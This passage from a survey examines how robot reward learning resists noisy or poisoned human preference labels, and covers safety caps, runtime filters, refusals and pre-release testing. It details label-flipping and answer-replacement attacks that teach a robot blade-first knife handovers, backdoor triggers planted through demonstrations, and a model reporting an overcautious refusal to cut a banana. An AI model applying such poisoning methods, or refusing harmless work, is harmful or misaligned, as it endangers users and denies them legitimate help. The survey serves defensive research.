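Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, built a filter on this idea and added it to PEBBLE, the comparison method that lets the robot explore before anyone judges it. For each comparison, the program calculates how surprising the trainer's choice is, as $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. It trusts the label if

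$$-\ln P \;<\; -\ln\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho + \beta_t\, s$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels trusted in the previous update, $s$ is the standard deviation of the surprise values, and $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training.

If the model gives every trusted label a probability of at least 90%, $\rho$ is $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.105, and the first two terms on the right add up to 2.30, the surprise of a label with a 10% probability. Ten percent is the highest probability a wrong label can have when the correct one has at least 90%. The last term adds tolerance because practice keeps producing movements for which the model's predictions aren't yet reliable. If $s$ is 0.5, the program at first rejects only labels with a probability below 2.2%, and later those below 6.1%.

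If the model gives a label less than a 1 in 1,000 chance, the program reverses the label and trains on the reversed version. It leaves out labels that are more likely than this but still too unlikely to trust.

The filter is least useful at the start, when the reward model is untrained. Cheng and colleagues therefore give the reward model a warm start. While the robot explores, the reward model learns to predict the exploration reward, which is higher for unfamiliar states. The program then keeps the policy, the value estimates and the reward model when it begins to learn from preferences. PEBBLE keeps only the policy, and with 30% of labels false, its performance dropped sharply when it began to learn from preferences. On the two-legged walking task at this error rate, the return was 431 for PEBBLE, 457 for the filter without the warm start, and 741 for the filter with the warm start.

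The researchers ran tests on six simulated tasks, flipping correct labels at random. The table shows averages over five error rates, up to 30%.

| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs (return) | 692 | 838 |
| Running (return) | 605 | 602 |
| Walking on four legs (return) | 209 | 416 |
| Pressing a button (success) | 50% | 86% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole (success) | 19% | 52% |
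| Hammering (success) | 26% | 42% |

The researchers supplied more labels at higher error rates, so the averages don't show how many extra labels the method needed. With 10,000 labels, the button-pressing robot succeeded 99.9% of the time when 10% were false but only 39% of the time when 30% were false. Doubling the number of labels, with 30% still false, raised the success rate to 80%. For hammering with 30% false labels, the researchers used 80,000 comparisons. One person would need between 67 and 111 hours to label that many at three to five seconds each, the time Christiano and colleagues' contractors took.

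A much simpler filter achieved part of the same improvement. It discards up to 30% of the labels, starting with those that have the highest loss. When 30% of the labels were false, the filter raised PEBBLE's success rate from 22% to 74% on the button task and from 9% to 38% on hammering. RIME reached 80% and 59%. However, the filter's 30% limit matched the true error rate, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

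Cheng and colleagues also recruited five students with no background in robotics and told them only that the simulated one-legged robot should do backflips. The students gave 100 labels, nearly 40% of which disagreed with a reward that experts had written. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips, and PEBBLE did much worse. This test is better evidence of how the methods handle real people's feedback than tests with randomly flipped labels, but it covers only one task, and the students may sometimes have been right when they disagreed with the experts' reward.

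### Three models that check one another

A reward model that chooses its own training data can reinforce its mistakes. If it wrongly favours fast handovers, it discards labels that favour slow ones because they contradict its predictions. Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this in *TREND* by training three reward models at once.

The models start from different random weights and train on the comparisons in different orders, so they don't all make the same mistakes. In each batch, model 1 picks the 60% of comparisons that it predicts best for model 2 to train on. Model 2 picks for model 3, and model 3 picks for model 1.

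The robot also gets one to three expert demonstrations of each task, which it copies before and during practice. At first they make up half of the data in each batch that trains the policy, and their share later falls to a quarter.

Huang and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks (pressing a button, opening a drawer and hammering) with 20% to 40% of labels flipped at random. Even with 40% flipped, the robot succeeded more than 80% of the time on each task. On the button task at that error rate, PEBBLE failed completely, while the three models without a demonstration succeeded about 40% of the time. Adding one demonstration raised their success rate to about 90%. PEBBLE with the same demonstration did much worse, so the demonstration alone wasn't enough.

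On the hammering task with 40% false labels, about 80% of the labels the models kept were correct. If they kept 60% of the data, they removed about 70% of the false labels and about 20% of the correct ones. The method works best when the share it keeps is close to the share of labels that are correct, so the developer needs a rough idea of the error rate.

The researchers also replaced the artificial trainer with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model from 2024, which compared images of the two attempts. On the drawer task, 36.4% of its labels were wrong. An existing method that trained on all the labels succeeded about 20% of the time, or 40% with a demonstration, while TREND succeeded about 90% of the time. On the other two tasks, up to half of the model's labels were wrong and both methods performed poorly. When half the answers to a yes-or-no question are wrong, they may contain no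 information for a filter to recover. A newer model might label these tasks more accurately.

TREND assumes that the demonstrations are good. For the button task, a single recording initially supplied half of the data in each policy batch. A company that distrusts its raters could use TREND to limit their influence, but would give much more influence to the operator who recorded the demonstration.

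### Rewarding similarity to preferred behaviour

SARA, the method in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025), splits every pair of recordings, putting the ones trainers preferred in one set and the ones they rejected in another, instead of judging labels one at a time. If a trainer called two recordings equal, both go into both sets.

One network turns each recording into a list of numbers, and a second network combines a random group of recordings into a single summary. Training makes the summaries of two preferred groups more similar to each other and less similar to the summaries of non-preferred groups. Because the groups change on every pass through the data, the networks have to learn what most preferred recordings have in common, and a few mislabelled recordings have little effect on the summary.

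After training, the program summarises the whole preferred set as $z_p^*$. The reward at step $t$ is the cosine similarity between that summary and a summary $z_t$ of the robot's attempt so far:

$$r_t = \cos(z_t,\, z_p^*)$$

It is close to 1 when the attempt resembles the preferred recordings.

The researchers took between 100 and 500 pairs per task, mostly labelled by people, and flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random. The robot then learned only from stored recordings. The table compares the method's scores on three of the six main tasks with those of Preference Transformer, which fits an ordinary reward model to the comparisons, and DPPO, which learns a policy directly.

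| Task and method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, practice recordings: Preference Transformer | 74.5 | 86.3 | 49.8 | 58.7 |
| Hopper, practice recordings: DPPO | 69.0 | 70.8 | 68.7 | 32.5 |
| Hopper, practice recordings: SARA | 84.7 | 83.7 | 82.9 | 65.8 |
| Hopper, many expert recordings: Preference Transformer | 89.6 | 78.5 | 68.1 | 53.1 |
| Hopper, many expert recordings: DPPO | 108.1 | 100.3 | 28.9 | 55.1 |
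| Hopper, many expert recordings: SARA | 80.5 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 83.4 |
| Kitchen, mixed recordings: Preference Transformer | 53.3 | 53.4 | 44.7 | 49.5 |
| Kitchen, mixed recordings: DPPO | 43.6 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 49.3 |
| Kitchen, mixed recordings: SARA | 50.5 | 50.3 | 49.0 | 42.7 |

SARA's scores were steadier than its rivals' as the error rate rose to 20%. But DPPO scored much higher on the expert recordings when at least 90% of labels were left unchanged, and both rivals beat SARA in the kitchen when 40% of labels were flipped. Across six tasks and four error rates, SARA beat Preference Transformer in 16 of 24 comparisons and DPPO in 18. Rajaram and colleagues report that these differences are statistically significant, but the 24 results come from six datasets, so they aren't independent and the evidence is weaker than the test suggests. The researchers recommend SARA for labels from non-experts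 and don't claim that it should replace ordinary reward models when the labels are good.

Splitting the pairs has a drawback for safety. If people prefer a slow blade-first handover to a fast one, an ordinary reward model learns only that the slow one is better than the fast one, but SARA puts the slow one in the preferred set alongside recordings of good behaviour. SARA might also undervalue correct but rare behaviour, because a careful knife handover may look unlike most of the preferred recordings.

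### Random mistakes and chosen ones

The main tests of RIME, TREND and SARA used labels that a program had flipped at random. Random errors are spread across all the comparisons, so correct labels form a majority in almost any group of similar ones. For example, if 10% of all labels are false, the chance that false labels outnumber correct ones among 20 knife pairs is less than one in a million. A filter that follows the majority therefore usually works.

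An attacker can concentrate false labels until they form the majority. After the earlier attack with nine flipped labels, a knife label has a surprise of 0.80 if it favours the handle and 0.60 if it favours the blade. Both are far below the threshold of 2.30 from the RIME example, so the filter would accept all the labels. If the attacker flipped 17 labels, one honest label for the handle would remain against 19 for the blade. Its surprise would be 3.0, so the filter would discard it as a mistake.

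Passing data between three models wouldn't help, because all three would learn from the same knife labels. This is one reason the borrowed defences that Wu and colleagues tested did little against labels that an attacker had chosen to flip. A method can work when 40% of the labels are randomly wrong and still fail when an attacker changes less than 0.1% of them.

Some evidence suggests that RIME can handle more than random errors. It did well with B-Pref's short-sighted artificial teacher, whose mistakes follow a pattern, and with the five students. But neither the teacher nor the students were trying to make the robot learn something in particular.

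### A guarantee against any corrupted share

Mathematicians can ask for a stronger result, one that holds whatever the attacker does with a limited share of the data. Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume that an adversary can change a share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons in any way. They measure the damage as

$$V^{\pi^*}(r) - V^{\hat\pi}(r)$$

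which is how much less true reward the learned policy $\hat\pi$ earns than the best policy $\pi^*$.

Their method looks for the reward weights $\theta$ that best explain the data after leaving out the share that the adversary may have changed:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta\ \max_{|S|=(1-\varepsilon)n}\ \sum_{(A,B)\in S} \log P(A \succ B \mid \theta)$$

$S$ is the set of comparisons the program keeps from the original $n$, and $A$ is the recording that the trainer chose. The program alternates between choosing weights and choosing which comparisons to keep. It then gives the reward to a reinforcement learning method that can tolerate some corrupted recordings.

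How fast the bound on the loss grows with the corrupted share, $\varepsilon$, depends on how well the data covers the possible behaviours. If the data covers all of them well, the bound grows almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so halving the corrupted share roughly halves the bound. Under a weaker coverage condition, the bound grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so halving the corrupted share reduces the bound by only about 16%.

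In the weaker case, the program also plans more cautiously. It finds the reward functions that fit the data and plans using the one that gives the lowest score. If 20 disputed comparisons leave it unclear whether a blade-first handover is good or terrible, the robot might leave the knife on the counter.

The bounds are loose for long tasks. With good coverage, the bound contains a factor of $H^3$, where $H$ is the number of steps. Suppose an attempt has 100 steps and a maximum reward of 1 per step, or 100 in total. Ignoring the other factors, the bound falls below 100 only if $\varepsilon$ is less than 0.01%, or one comparison in 10,000. With more corruption than that, the bound does not rule out the robot losing the entire reward. The proof also assumes that the rewards and the environment's behaviour are both linear functions of known features, a strong assumption for a robot arm in a kitchen.

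A small average loss can also hide a serious failure. If knives make up 0.2% of a robot's tasks, it could get every knife handover wrong and still do well overall. Trimming might even help the attacker. After the nine flips, the labels that favour the handle fit worse than those that favour the blade, so a program that deleted knife labels would remove the honest ones for the handle. These failures are consistent with the theorem, which limits the average loss and needs enough data about every kind of behaviour. For rare hazards, a developer would need more comparisons or a limit on the robot's movements that doesn't depend on labels.

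### Replacing the reward during practice

Yang, Lyu and colleagues, in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, study a robot that asks for comparisons while it learns. The program compares each new behaviour with a fixed reference behaviour $m$ times and converts the share of wins into a reward estimate. The attacker intercepts the answers and tries to make them look as if they came from a different reward:

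$$r^{\dagger}(\tau) = \begin{cases} r^*(\tau) & \text{if } \tau \text{ follows the target policy} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward, which is never negative. The attacker only needs to make every other behaviour look worthless, and doesn't have to praise the target behaviour.

Suppose raters compare different ways of handing over a knife with leaving it on the counter, which has a true reward of 0. A handle-first handover has a true reward of 0.9 and a blade-first one 0.3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, honest raters prefer the handle-first handover to leaving the knife on the counter 71% of the time, and the blade-first one 57% of the time. An attacker replaces the answers about handle-first handovers with coin tosses and leaves those about blade-first ones alone. The handle-first handover now wins only 50% of the time, compared with 57% for the blade-first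 one, so the robot learns to offer the blade. To anyone reading the answers, the raters would seem indifferent between a handle-first handover and leaving the knife on the counter.

The attacker also needs to intervene less often as the attack succeeds, because a robot that has learned the target behaviour rarely tries anything else. The researchers demonstrated this on a simulated 11 by 11 grid. Moving right earned an average reward of 0.8 and moving down 0.2, the lowest of the five available actions. Under attack, the program learned to move down from every square, and the number of attacked attempts grew more slowly than the total number of attempts.

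Their defence assumes that the attacker can change at most $C$ of the $m$ answers about each behaviour. If $\bar{o}$ is the observed share of wins, the program replaces it with

$$o' = \bar{o} + \frac{C}{C+m}\,(1-\bar{o})$$

This raises low scores more than high ones, because an attacker may have caused the low scores. The robot is then more likely to try the low-scoring behaviours again. If $C$ is zero, the scores don't change.

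The correction can't reverse a false ranking on its own. If an attacker changes 20 of 100 comparisons, a handle-first handover that should win 71 wins only 51, while the blade-first one wins 57. The correction raises their scores to 0.59 and 0.64, so the blade-first handover still ranks higher. With 1,000 comparisons and the same 20 changes, the handle-first handover wins about 691 and the blade-first one 574, so the ranking is correct. The proof works because the program requests so many comparisons that the attacker can change only a tiny share of them.

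In the grid test, the defended program chose the best action 97.72% of the time under attack, as often as an ordinary program that wasn't attacked. But with Yang and colleagues' reported settings, their formula requires about eight trillion comparisons per behaviour, which only a program could answer. The attacker could change fewer than one in a million of them. The attack that took over the undefended program had no such limit, so the two results don't show how much the correction itself helped. The attacker in the defence test also only turned wins into losses, although the proof covers other changes within the limit.

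The researchers acknowledge that no algorithm can defend against an attacker who can change every label. A company therefore has to secure the system that collects the labels, whatever defences it uses during training.

### Removing the labels that could do most damage

Yang, Xu and Lai, who designed the label-flipping attack on direct preference optimisation (DPO), have also proposed a defence. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, again study simple policies, for which each flipped label pushes the training by a fixed amount. For pair $i$, the size of the push is

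$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert v_i\rVert$$

where $v_i$ is the difference between the features of the two options and $\beta$ is a DPO setting. The size is the same whichever option won, so the developer can calculate it before training without knowing which labels are false.

One version of the defence, Trim-K, deletes the $K$ pairs with the largest possible pushes, where $K$ is the maximum number of labels the attacker could have flipped. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight, and neither version involves identifying the false labels.

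For Trim-K, the researchers prove that the training signal differs from that of ordinary DPO on honest data by at most

$$\frac{K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

Here $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest possible push among the $N$ pairs, and $\delta$ is the largest that remains after the deletions. The first term is the harm from deleting honest data, and the second is the harm that flips among the remaining pairs can still do.

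Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, the attacker can flip 100, the 100 largest pushes are 2 each, and none of the others exceeds 0.5. Without a defence, the attacker can shift the average by up to 0.020. After the deletions, they can shift it by only 0.005, but the deletions themselves could distort the average by up to 0.025. The total bound is then 0.030, which is worse than having no defence. The formula always gives a worse bound with the defence, because it adds to the attacker's original maximum. The actual distortion from the deletions may be much smaller than its bound, so experiments have to show whether the defence is worthwhile.

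The researchers tested it on 160,000 comparisons of online text with 30% of the labels flipped, which they call a severe stress test. They measured how far each policy was from one trained on the honest labels, with zero meaning no difference. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest pushes, ordinary DPO scored 0.155, Trim-K 0.018 and the softer version 0.064. The improvement was much smaller against an attacker who chose flips to teach a particular target policy. DPO with an added penalty for moving away from the starting policy scored 0.130, and adding Trim-K reduced this only to 0.118.

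The defence therefore works best against an attacker who flips exactly the labels it deletes. Yang and colleagues found that versions with the penalty did better than ordinary DPO when the attacker could flip 20% to 30% of the labels. When the attacker could flip fewer, losing or down-weighting good data could do more harm than the attack. If the developer sets $K$ too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

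On a robot, Trim-K could delete the comparisons that matter most for safety. A handle-first handover and a blade-first one differ greatly in where the blade points, so a label on that pair could have a large effect whether it is false or honest. Deleting all 20 knife comparisons would stop the attacker from teaching the robot to offer the blade, but it would also stop honest trainers from correcting a robot that already does. Deleting them would be acceptable if the robot had learned safe handovers from its demonstrations.

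Of these methods, researchers have tested only Trim-K and its softer version on both random and deliberately chosen flips, and those tests used text. RIME, TREND and SARA have been tested on simulated robots, but not against an attacker with a target. The grid test used only chosen changes. Mandal and colleagues' proof covers both kinds of error because it allows an adversary to change the data in any way, although Yang and colleagues list the work among methods for random noise and shifts in the data. None of the defences described here has been tested on a real robot against deliberately false labels.

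### Removing the reason to lie

A company can also choose a rule for combining answers that gives people no reason to exaggerate. Suppose five people are asked how fast a robot should move when it carries a knife, and they really want 10, 15, 20, 25 and 60 centimetres per second. If the company uses the average, honest answers give 26, but the last person can raise this to the 60 they want by asking for 230.

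If the company uses the median, the result is 20. The last person can't raise it by asking for more, and asking for less than 20 would move it further from what they want. The same reasoning applies to the others, so nobody gains by lying if each person has one ideal speed and likes other speeds less the further they are from it. If malicious raters are a minority, the median also stays between the lowest and highest honest answers.

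However, the median ignores how strongly people feel. In the earlier handover example, the average favoured slow handovers because the people with a tremor felt so strongly. The median favours quick ones because it is 1, the slight preference of the larger group. Using the average would protect the people with a tremor only if everyone answered honestly. If the larger group claimed a difference of 2 instead of 1, the average would become 0.2, favouring quick handovers.

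Rules like this are also hard to extend beyond a single quantity such as speed. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when people can rank three or more options in any order, and any option can win, only one kind of non-random voting rule never rewards lying. It follows one person's ranking, so a corrupt rater in that position would have complete control.

Paying raters when they agree with one another can discourage honesty. If 80% of raters miss a blade that points at someone for half a second, a rater who notices it will usually earn more by keeping quiet. Paying for correct answers to test questions avoids this problem, but only for hazards that the developer has already thought of.

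None of these rules changes what a malicious rater wants. A rater who wants the robot to offer knives blade first can truthfully report that preference, and it will count toward the median like any other answer.

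## Safety limits, refusals and tests after training

A rater who honestly prefers blade-first handovers can pass an honesty check, so developers also need safeguards that work when the feedback is bad. They can cap the harm a policy may cause during training, block dangerous movements while the robot works, make it refuse some commands, and test it before release. These safeguards don't rely on the raters' preferences, but somebody still has to recognise the danger and describe it correctly.

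### A cap on expected harm

When a single reward covers both speed and safety, enough speed can make up for some danger. Constrained training measures harm separately, as a cost. The program looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep every expected cost within a cap:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c_{i,t}\Big] \le b_i \ \text{ for every hazard } i$$

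Here $c_{i,t}$ is the cost for hazard $i$ at step $t$, and $b_i$ is the cap on that hazard.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this to SPOC, a VLA that finds and picks up objects in simulated houses. The reward depends only on whether the robot completes the task, so it doesn't discourage breaking things on the way. The researchers therefore added two costs. The first is 1 if the robot moves or turns one unrelated object further than a set threshold, and 2 if it does this to two or more. The second covers danger to the robot itself, such as repeated collisions with walls.

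Developers usually enforce a cap by turning it into a penalty with an adjustable price, $\lambda$. The program maximises

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - b\big)$$

where $J_r$ is the expected reward and $J_c$ the expected cost. It raises $\lambda$ while the cost is above the cap and lowers it when the cost is below.

In the first knife example, a blade-first handover scored −2 and a handle-first one −6. If each blade-first handover counts as one violation, a penalty of 4 per violation makes the two equally attractive, and any larger penalty makes the robot prefer the handle. But a cap averaging 0.05 violations per handover still lets the robot offer the blade 5% of the time. Doing so raises its average reward from −6 to −5.8, so the best policy under the cap offers the blade as often as the cap allows. A cap on the average over all the robot's tasks would be weaker still, because so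 few of them involve knives, so a developer would need a separate cap for knife handovers.

*SafeVLA* compared the method with FLaRe, which uses reinforcement learning to improve task success but doesn't include safety costs in training. Constrained training reduced the total safety cost by 83.58% on average and raised the success rate by 3.85%. In extreme failures, its cost was 2.20, compared with 71.68 for FLaRe. The improvement largely held when the colours, lighting and materials in the houses changed. But about a sixth of the average cost remained, and all these results come from simulation.

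Demonstrations on the *SafeVLA* project page show why a success label isn't enough. One robot without the safety training pushed a cooler, scattered billiard balls across the floor and repeatedly hit a drawer, but still picked up the bowl it was sent to get. Another dragged a pitchfork so that its tines shot forward.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that adjustable penalties often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. It trains a program to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still stay out of danger. The robot is trained to maximise reward while it can, and to recover when it is near an unsafe state. Across five sets of navigation and manipulation tasks, this method reduced the total score for safety violations by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points over SafeVLA.

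### Who decides what counts as harm

A program calculates SafeVLA's safety costs from the positions of objects in the simulator, so a rater can't corrupt these costs by mislabelling recordings. However, the program covers only the hazards it was written to detect. Its object cost penalises a robot for disturbing unrelated objects, so a robot that points a knife at someone without disturbing any doesn't incur that cost.

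A real kitchen has no simulator to report the position of every object, so the harm signal has to come from sensors, people or another model. ShieldVLA uses a vision-language model to score images against a written rubric, so people don't have to label harm by hand. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video model to predict the result of an action and how unsafe it will be, so that a VLA can learn from predicted accidents. An attacker might then target the rubric or the scoring model's training data.

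Suppose people label 100 blade-first handovers as harmful (1) or harmless (0), and the program uses the average label as the cost of offering the blade. With honest labels the cost is 1, so a cap of 0.05 on the average cost per handover lets the robot offer the blade in 5% of handovers. If an attacker falsely marks 50 of the 100 as harmless, the learned cost falls to 0.5 and the permitted share doubles to 10%. The attacker would have to falsify 95 labels before the robot could offer the blade every time. A cap is harder to defeat than a preference, because an attacker can reverse a preference by falsifying slightly more than half the labels, but even a partly successful attack on a cap makes the robot more dangerous. If different people labelled harm and rated performance, an attacker would at least have to corrupt both groups.

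### Blocking movements while the robot works

Constraints learned in training affect what the robot tends to do, but a neural network still controls its movements and can make mistakes. *VLSA* (2025) makes this criticism of SafeVLA and adds a separate safety layer that works while the robot is acting and needs no further training.

Such a layer can check each proposed movement against limits on speed, force and distance. If a movement breaks a limit, a filter can replace it with the nearest one that doesn't:

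$$a_t = \arg\min_{a \,\in\, \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s_t)} \lVert a - a^{\pi}_t \rVert^2$$

The policy's proposal is $a^{\pi}_t$, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s_t)$ is the set of movements the rules allow in the current state.

For example, a rule might limit the knife's speed towards a person to

$$v \le k\,(d - d_{\min})$$

where $d$ is the distance between them. If $k$ is 1 per second and $d_{\min}$ is 10 cm, the limit is 50 cm per second at a distance of 60 cm, and 10 cm per second at 20 cm. Suppose the knife is 60 cm away and the policy proposes moving it towards the person at 80 cm per second and sideways at 30. The filter reduces the forward speed to 50 and leaves the sideways speed alone. As the knife gets closer, the limit falls towards zero, so the robot stops short and the person has to reach for the knife.

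This prevents a fast stab, but a fast blade-first handover only becomes a slow one, because that is the nearest permitted movement. If the robot already moves slowly, the filter changes nothing. The table shows how different limits would affect stabs and blade-first handovers.

| Limit | Fast, blade first | Slow, blade first |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slows the knife down | No effect |
| Distance | Stops the knife 10 cm away | Stops the knife 10 cm away, with the blade towards the hand |
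| Force | May reduce the injury after contact | May reduce the injury after contact |
| Blade direction | Blocks the handover | Blocks the handover |

A force limit gives less protection against a knife than against a blunt object because the knife concentrates the force. Ten newtons spread over 10 square centimetres of a padded gripper produce a pressure of 0.01 newtons per square millimetre. The same force on a blade tip with an area of 0.1 square millimetres produces 10,000 times the pressure.

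A direction rule works at any speed, and the caregiving robot described earlier had one. But to follow it, the robot has to recognise the knife, find the blade and know where the person is. The rule also has to cover scissors, skewers and broken glass.

Li and colleagues warn that a correct safety decision can be useless if the check takes too long. If a filter takes 0.2 seconds to respond, a knife moving at 80 cm per second travels another 16 cm before its speed changes. A simple distance check can run much faster than a large model that has to interpret the scene, so it makes sense to use both. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a similar combination of broad reasoning about safety and a low-level system for avoiding collisions.

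A movement can be safe at one moment but leave the robot badly placed for the next. For example, a robot that freezes beside a child while holding a knife may be within its speed limit but still endanger the child. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore checks whether each candidate movement is predicted to be safe and whether the robot can still complete the task afterwards.

### When disobedience is better

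A robot could also refuse a dangerous command, even from its owner. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, give the example of a self-driving car that should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

In their model, the person and the robot want the same outcome, but only the person knows exactly what that is. The person tends to give good orders and sometimes makes mistakes. The robot uses each order as evidence of what the person wants, then chooses the action that seems best. The advantage of allowing disobedience is

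$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's choice}) - R(\text{person's order})\big]$$

Milli and colleagues prove that, if the robot's model is right and each decision is independent of the next, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. It does better if the person sometimes gives the wrong order.

Suppose a robot starts with a 5% belief that someone really wants a knife blade first, perhaps because they are wearing protective gloves. Someone who wants this asks for it 90% of the time, and someone who doesn't asks for it by mistake 10% of the time. After one such order, the probability that the person means it is

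$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} = 0.32$$

The probability that the person means it is 0.81 after a second order and 0.97 after a third. If obeying is better than offering the handle by 1 when the person means it and worse by 10 when they don't, the expected gain from obeying is −1.1 after the second order and +0.7 after the third. The robot therefore obeys after the third order but not the second.

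That may be reasonable for an owner who made a considered choice, but a malicious user could repeat the order three times. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the person and the robot share a goal. It also includes no separate protection for a third person who might get hurt.

The robot's model of what a person cares about may also be wrong. Milli and colleagues found that leaving out something the person cares about made the robot disobey too often, while including irrelevant details made it more obedient. For example, a robot whose model includes speed but not blade direction might learn that its owner likes quick service. It could then treat "turn the handle towards me" as a mistake and ignore it, which would be worse than blind obedience. The researchers suggest using a simpler estimate of the person's preferences, which almost always leads the robot to follow a first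 order. If a robot using this estimate would disobey the first order, its model is probably missing something. They conclude that robots with imperfect models should err on the side of obedience.

### How well models recognise dangerous requests

A robot that runs on a language model can refuse a dangerous request only if the model recognises the danger. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) asked four chatbots whether each of 31 harmful robot tasks was acceptable. It ran each prompt once, on the versions available in December 2023.

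| Chatbot | Harmful tasks it accepted | Share of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 32% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 26% |
| Gemini | 3 | 10% |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 3% |

All four chatbots accepted a task that involved taking away a person's mobility aid without permission. They all rejected a task labelled "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. The chatbots seem to have detected a crime more reliably when the task named it than when the task only described it. Azeem and colleagues count a model as unsafe if it accepts even one harmful task, so all four failed. These models are old, and they filled in a table instead of controlling a robot, so the results are weak evidence of how often current robots would fail. Testing with descriptions of harmful acts is still useful, because an attacker is unlikely to name the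 crime.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger test called ASIMOV. Its questions come from altered photographs of homes and offices, reports of injuries treated in American hospitals, and ethical dilemmas. The model reads or sees a situation and decides whether an instruction is undesirable. The researchers then compare its answers with people's.

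They also tested constitutions, which are lists of written rules added to the model's prompt. To imitate a compromised model, they told it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still follow its constitution strictly. The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people.

| Rules in the prompt | Normal model | Model told to reverse good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% |
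| 32 generated rules (about 12,500 characters) | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 generated rules (about 298,000 characters) | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Detailed rules made a large difference to the compromised model because they left less for it to interpret. A rule against leaving a fenced area, unlike "avoid harm", doesn't depend on the model's idea of harm. The longest constitution gave the best average, 84.3%, but a robot would have to process it with every decision. The comparison with no rules is slightly unfair because the researchers asked a vaguer question when the model had no rules.

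The reversed model is a milder case than a poisoned one, because the prompt that corrupted it also told it to keep following the constitution, an order an attacker would have no reason to include. Sermanet and colleagues propose putting the rules in a separate, protected "safety brain" that checks the main model's instructions. In a test with seven harmful driving commands, some versions of this checker caught all seven. But the test contained no harmless commands, so a checker that rejected everything would also have scored 100%. Excessive caution is possible, since in a live demonstration the model objected to cutting a banana because bananas are fragile.

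Sermanet and colleagues list pointing a knife at a person as something a robot shouldn't do. But to catch a robot that has learned to offer the blade when someone makes a harmless request, a checker would have to examine the planned movement or watch it happen.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) expanded the test with videos and questions about physical limits. Models still had trouble with images and video and with the limits of particular robot bodies, and smaller or faster models typically did worse. In July 2026, Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how a model coordinates safety measures and deals with uncertainty. The model card for its *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, released the same month, reports significant gains at following safety instructions and monitoring people's safety. It also tells users not to use the model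 where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage, which seems to include handing someone a knife.

### What 300 safe handovers prove

Before selling a robot, a company could have it hand over a knife 300 times and check every attempt. If the true rate of harmful handovers is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

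$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.00994$$

After 300 harmless handovers, the company can say with 95% confidence that the robot harms someone in less than about 1% of handovers. At a rate of 1%, a robot that performed ten handovers a day would hurt someone every ten days on average, so the company needs a much longer test.

The result also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose bad demonstrations have given the robot a backdoor, and the trigger is an object that appears in one in 10,000 handovers. The chance of meeting it at least once in the test is

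$$1 - 0.9999^{300} \approx 0.03$$

or 3%. In the other 97% of such tests, the robot could pass perfectly even if it offered the blade every time the trigger appeared. To have a 95% chance of meeting the trigger, the company would need nearly 30,000 handovers, or about 500 hours at one minute each. A fleet of 1,000 robots performing ten handovers a day would meet it about once a day.

An attacker can make random testing even less useful by choosing an object that the test laboratory doesn't have. The company could instead vary the scene deliberately. Testing 200 common kitchen objects with ten handovers each takes 2,000 handovers. If the trigger is a pair of objects, there are 19,900 possible pairs, and testing each pair ten times takes 199,000 handovers. Triggers that combine an object with a phrase or an arm starting position add many more possibilities. Deliberate tests are good at ruling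 out particular triggers, but they can't rule out all of them.

Industrial safety standards require far lower failure rates than a few hundred trials can demonstrate. Jindal and colleagues say AI systems should eventually meet two of these standards, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1. For a safety function in continuous use, the least demanding level of IEC 61508 allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, which is 34 years for one robot or about 12 days for 1,000 robots. This is one reason to put a simple speed limit in a separate controller, which engineers can analyse part by part, instead of relying on a neural network to keep the robot slow.

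### Benchmarks for robot safety

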